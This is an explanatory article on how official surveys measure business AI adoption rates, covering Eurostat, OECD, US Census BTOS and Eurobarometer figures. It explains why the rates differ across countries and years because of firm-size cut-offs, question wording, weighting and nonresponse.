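Firms mostly report using AI for office work and sales. Of the German firms that used AI in 2026, 35% used it for marketing or sales, 31% for business administration and 28% for accounting, controlling or financial management. Of the EU manufacturers that used AI, 30.4% used it for marketing or sales and 27.1% for administration or management, according to Eurostat figures cited by Inzonex, so manufacturers often use AI in the office instead of on the production line.

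Among German firms that did not use AI in 2026, only 18% had ever considered it. Their reasons for deciding against it included data protection, a lack of knowledge, unclear legal consequences and incompatibility with existing equipment or software. Some also mentioned high costs and ethical concerns.

These answers come from about 11% of German firms, the non-users that had considered AI. Non-users make up 63% of all German firms, so roughly half of all firms neither used AI nor had ever considered it, and the survey does not collect their reasons.

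## How far can the rates be compared between countries and years?

The first official adoption rates ranged from 1.5% in Korea to 14.1% in Japan, both for 2017. The table shows the results Ek and Montagnier collected from five countries.

| Country | Year of use | Units covered | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2017 | Firms with at least 20 employees | 4.0% |
| Denmark | 2019 | Firms with at least 10 employees | 6.0% |
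| France | 2018 | Firms with at least 10 employees | 11.4% (preliminary) |
| Japan | 2017 | Firms with at least 100 employees | 14.1% |
| Korea | 2017 | Establishments with at least 10 employees | 1.5% |
| Korea | 2018 | Establishments with at least 10 employees | 2.1% |

Some of the differences may be real. Ek and Montagnier note that large firms and high-tech firms tend to adopt AI first, and that firms often combine AI with cloud computing, big data analysis and connected devices, which may be more common in some countries than in others. But the statistical offices also surveyed different kinds of firms and asked them different questions.

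### Which firms a survey covers

Leaving out small firms raises the measured adoption rate wherever large firms use AI more. The table illustrates this with invented figures for two countries that have the same mix of firms and the same adoption rates in each size class.

| Size class | Share of all firms | Adoption rate | AI users per 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 84% | 10% | 8.4 |
| Medium | 13% | 20% | 2.6 |
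| Large | 3% | 40% | 1.2 |

If one country surveys all these firms, its rate is 8.4 + 2.6 + 1.2 = 12.2%. If a second country leaves out firms with fewer than 50 employees, it finds 3.8 users among the remaining 16 firms, or 23.8%. The second country's rate is nearly twice as high, although their firms are identical.

Japan surveyed only firms with at least 100 employees, which probably raised its rate. Canada's minimum of 20 should have raised its rate too, yet it was still below the rates in Denmark and France. With a common minimum, the gap between Canada and those two countries would probably be wider.

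There is no standard correction for this effect because the link between firm size and AI use varies. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smallest and largest US firms used AI more than those in between in the winter of 2023–24. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) finds that leaving out firms with fewer than 10 employees makes little difference to the US rate. It makes a large difference in Spain because those firms are about half as likely to use AI as larger ones.

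Korea surveyed establishments rather than firms, which probably lowered its rate. If a retailer has a head office and 19 shops, each with at least 10 employees, and uses AI only at the head office, it would count as one user out of one in a survey of firms but one out of 20 in a survey of establishments.

The choice of industries has less effect on the overall rate. Canada and Japan both included finance and insurance, which the Eurostat survey leaves out, but there are few finance firms. If they made up 3% of all firms and 20% of them used AI, including them would raise a rate of 4% to only about 4.5%.

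### What the question asks

Reference periods differ too. Statistics Canada asked whether a business had used AI in 2017, Eurostat asks about use at the time of the survey, and the US Census Bureau, in its most frequent survey, asks about the past two weeks. A garden centre that uses AI once a year to plan its stock would count as a user under the Canadian question, but under the American one only if it answered within two weeks of that use. A longer period can only raise the rate, though none of these surveys shows by how much.

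There is better evidence on how the definition of AI affects the rates, because the Census Bureau has used several definitions. In its Annual Business Survey, fewer than 6% of firms reported using at least one of five AI-related technologies in 2017, according to Dinlersoz and colleagues. The next round asked about "artificial intelligence" by name, and 3.2% of firms reported using it in 2016–2018. Part of the difference arose because the five technologies included voice recognition, which in its older forms followed fixed rules and would not count as AI today. Among US manufacturing plants in 2021, 23% used AI under a broad definition and 13% under a narrower one.

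Offices also treat "don't know" answers differently. Researchers using the Annual Business Survey divided the number of AI users by the number of firms that answered yes or no. The Census Bureau's fortnightly survey also includes firms that answered "don't know" in the denominator, which lowers the rate. Leaving them out would have raised an early result from 5.4% to 6.0%. That difference of 0.6 percentage points is larger than the gap between several countries that are next to each other in Eurostat's ranking.

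### The American wording change of 2025

The clearest evidence of how wording affects the rates comes from that fortnightly survey, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). From September 2023 to October 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025, it changed the phrase to "any of its business functions". The measured rate rose from about 10% to 17% almost at once, according to the St. Louis Fed.

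Actual AI use can't have grown that fast. The Federal Reserve (2026) calculates that the rate had risen by 3.9 percentage points in the year before the change, so the new wording added nearly as much as two years of growth at that pace. The trade publication TechInformed reports that the Census Bureau considered the effect large enough to start a new time series. Under the new wording, the rate stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

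The old question, which asked about using AI in producing goods or services, had made American firms look slow to adopt it. The main firm survey put the rate at 5% to 7%, while surveys of workers suggested that 35% to 40% of them used AI on the job. The St. Louis Fed's economists thought the question's wording explained most of this gap, and they tested the idea with Eurostat's data. About 21% of EU firms that use AI use it for production, compared with 35% for marketing or sales and 31% for organising business processes. On average, the share of firms using AI for any purpose was five times the share using it for production.

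They then applied the European pattern to the United States. About 7% of American firms used AI for production in early 2025, which would correspond to 34% using it for any purpose. That is about the same as the rate in the Netherlands and twice the 17% that the Census Bureau measured after it changed the question. The 10% using AI for production in October 2025 would correspond to 45%, which is even further from the Census Bureau's 17%.

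The wording explains much of the low American figure, but the European pattern does not fit American firms well. One possible reason is that American firms had only one question to answer, so a firm that used AI for marketing had nowhere else to report it and may have said yes to the old question anyway. The St. Louis Fed also suggests that Eurostat's list of eight technologies may remind respondents of uses that a general question with a few examples would not. Two longer supplements to the BTOS support this, since they asked about more technologies or more business functions and found higher rates.

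The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), a request to change the AI supplement, explains that the Bureau replaced a single question on technologies and applications with separate questions on AI techniques and business functions to make the concepts clearer. The new version went through two rounds of cognitive testing. Eurostat's technology list still combines techniques, such as machine learning, with applications, such as process automation.

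### Other surveys of European firms

In October 2026, the European Commission published a Eurobarometer, one of its regular opinion polls, on AI in small and medium-sized firms and somewhat larger "mid-caps". It found that 42% used AI or algorithmic management, according to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026). This is more than twice Eurostat's rate of 20% for 2025.

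A year of growth accounts for some of the difference, but the Eurobarometer also counts more kinds of system. Algorithmic management means digital systems that help managers organise staff or make decisions about tasks, schedules and performance. These systems can use AI but don't have to, so a firm whose scheduling software follows fixed rules could be among the 42%. *Close to two thirds of European SMEs already use or plan to* (2026) reports that a further 21% plan to use such systems in the coming years. The two groups add up to 63%, which readers could mistake for an adoption rate.

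The table compares the Eurobarometer with the Eurostat survey and both versions of the American question.

| Survey | Firms covered | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat survey, 2025 | At least 10 persons employed | Any of eight AI technologies | 20% |
| BTOS, autumn 2025 | Employers of any size | AI in producing goods or services | About 10% |
| BTOS, December 2025 to May 2026 | Employers of any size | AI in any business function | 17% to 20% |
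| Eurobarometer, 2026 | Small and medium-sized firms and mid-caps | AI or algorithmic management | 42% |

The EU and American rates now look almost the same. This is partly a coincidence, because the questions still differ and the American survey includes the smallest firms.

The European Investment Bank, the EU's lending institution, also asks firms about AI in its Investment Survey. The St. Louis Fed says this survey gives higher rates than the Eurostat survey or the BTOS, and that much of the difference comes from how it weights the answers. Weighting can change a rate a lot. In the invented country above, 12.2% of firms use AI. But if large firms employ half of all workers, medium firms 20% and small firms 30%, 27% of workers are at a firm that uses AI.

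Real figures show the same effect. In the United States, fewer than 6% of firms used the five AI-related technologies in 2017, but those firms employed 18% of workers. For more recent years, TechInformed quotes an estimate from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, another American survey, that 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI. The Federal Reserve's figure for the end of 2025 was 18% of firms. This gap is too wide to attribute safely to weighting alone, and the Federal Reserve also points to differences in the questions, in how much AI use counts as adoption, and in what respondents know about their firm.

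### Differences that remain inside the EU

The Eurostat survey avoids most of these problems because all countries start from the same questionnaire. Eurostat (2025) says some results are still less comparable because of small differences in translation, reference periods, question order and the treatment of missing answers. It adds notes to the data in these cases.

Question format also differs between countries. Ireland's list of tick boxes is easier to skim than Norway's series of yes-or-no questions, so Norway's survey may record more AI users. But Ireland's example of "data mining" could raise the Irish rate.

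Poland surveys legal units rather than enterprises, according to its quality report for 2024 (Regional Statistical Office in Szczecin, 2025). If a business group consists of three companies and one uses AI, Poland may count one AI user among three firms, while another country counts the whole group as a single firm that uses AI. This could lower the Polish rate, which was the second lowest in the EU in 2025, but probably only slightly, since most small enterprises are a single legal unit.

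Poland also adds national questions, which government bodies and other users can propose. These questions make its questionnaire longer than those of countries that use only Eurostat's questions, and tired respondents may read the technology list less carefully.

Of the 19,996 Polish firms in the sample, 68.2% responded. The office's report should assess whether the firms that did not respond differed from those that did, but the office notes only that the response rate was above 60%. If 8% of the firms that responded and 12% of the others used AI, the true rate would be 9.3%, not 8%. With a response rate of 10%, it would be 11.6%. The BTOS's first AI supplement had a response rate of around 10%, according to slides published by the National Academies, so the American results depend much more on how well the weights correct for firms that did not respond.

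Random sampling error is a smaller problem. Eurostat's guideline is that the standard error, which measures how much a result varies by chance from sample to sample, should not exceed 2 percentage points for a national rate or 5 points for a subgroup such as an industry. Poland's should be much smaller, because its survey used 13,543 responses. In a simple random sample of that size, a rate of 8.4% would have a standard error of about 0.24 points. Chance could therefore easily explain why Bulgaria, at 8.5%, ranked just above Poland in 2025, but not why Denmark's rate was 42%.

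None of these calculations cover respondents' mistakes. The Polish report states that "measurement error does not exist", which is hard to believe for a question about AI. Firms may overlook AI in software they bought. According to Dinlersoz and colleagues, they may also report minor uses, such as suggested replies to emails, as no use.

The ITU slides on the EU surveys also describe the opposite problem, over-reporting. Many products now include AI or claim to, and it is difficult to tell AI from other algorithms or real innovations from hype. A firm might therefore report using AI because a vendor put the word in an advertisement. There is no reason to expect the upward effect of hype on the rate to cancel out the downward effect of hidden AI, or either effect to be equally strong in every country.

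### Breaks between years

Respondents' idea of AI also changes over time. A manager who did not think of translation software as AI in 2021 may do so after using ChatGPT. The firm would then be counted as a new AI user without having changed anything. This may explain some of the growth in reported AI use since 2023, though the surveys can't show how much.

The item on pictures, video and sound was new to the technology list in 2025, the year the EU rate rose from 13.5% to 20.0%. Some of the 9.5% of firms that ticked it would have counted as users anyway because they also ticked an older item. The published figures show only that the rate on the old list would have been between 11.8%, the share of firms that used AI to analyse text, and 20.0%.

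The new item is very unlikely to explain the whole increase, though in theory it could. If the rate on the old list had stayed at 13.5%, about 87% of the firms using the older technologies would have been analysing text, up from 51% a year earlier. It is much more likely that use of the older technologies grew too.

National offices could settle this by recalculating the 2025 rate without the new item. Eurostat can't do it alone, because countries send it only totals, not individual firms' answers.

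The classification of industries also changed in 2026. Statistics Finland adopted the Finnish version on 26 November 2026, the day it published the year's results, and started a new table for AI use by industry. The 96% for publishing and ICT services is for a category in the new classification, so comparing it with an older figure for information and communication could be misleading. The overall rate should change little as long as the survey covers the same activities. When Eurostat last changed its classification, in 2009, it recalculated the results for 2003 to 2008, and it could do something similar for AI.

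### How much statisticians can repair

One reason to trust comparisons between EU countries is that a common questionnaire removes the largest known sources of error. All member states use the same minimum firm size, cover the same industries and offer nearly the same list of technologies. The remaining differences in method would have to be very large to produce the gap between Denmark and Romania. But respondents in 27 countries may still understand AI differently or fail to notice it in the software they buy, so differences of one or two points mean little.

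Comparing firms within a size class accounts for differences in the surveys' minimum firm sizes and in countries' shares of large firms. In 2026, Germany's overall rate was twice Latvia's, but among large firms the rates were much closer, at 73% and 62.9%. The method works only if both surveys use the same size classes, and it doesn't help if one survey asked about AI in production and the other about AI in general.

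The OECD has also worked from the answers of individual firms. These answers are confidential, so countries usually can't pool them. Instead, researchers write one computer program, and people with access to the data in each country run it and return only the summary results. Flavio Calvino and Luca Fontanelli used this approach for 11 countries in a 2023 study for the OECD.

The common program can apply the same minimum size, industries and weights everywhere, as long as each country's data include the necessary firms. It can also compare firms that match in both size and industry, which published tables rarely allow. If the questionnaires list the same technologies, it can calculate a rate from those alone. But it can't recover answers to questions an office never asked. For example, no program could have turned the old American answers about production into a rate for all business functions.

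Even perfectly comparable adoption rates would not measure how much firms use AI, because a single use is enough for a firm to count as a user. In the Eurobarometer, most users described their use as limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

The Census Bureau has tried several questions about how intensively firms use AI. It has asked firms whether their use was low, moderate or high, and manufacturing plants how much of a function, such as quality control, involved AI. In the BTOS supplement of 2023–24, only about a quarter of the firms that used AI used it for tasks that employees had previously done, and most of those reported a small number of such tasks.
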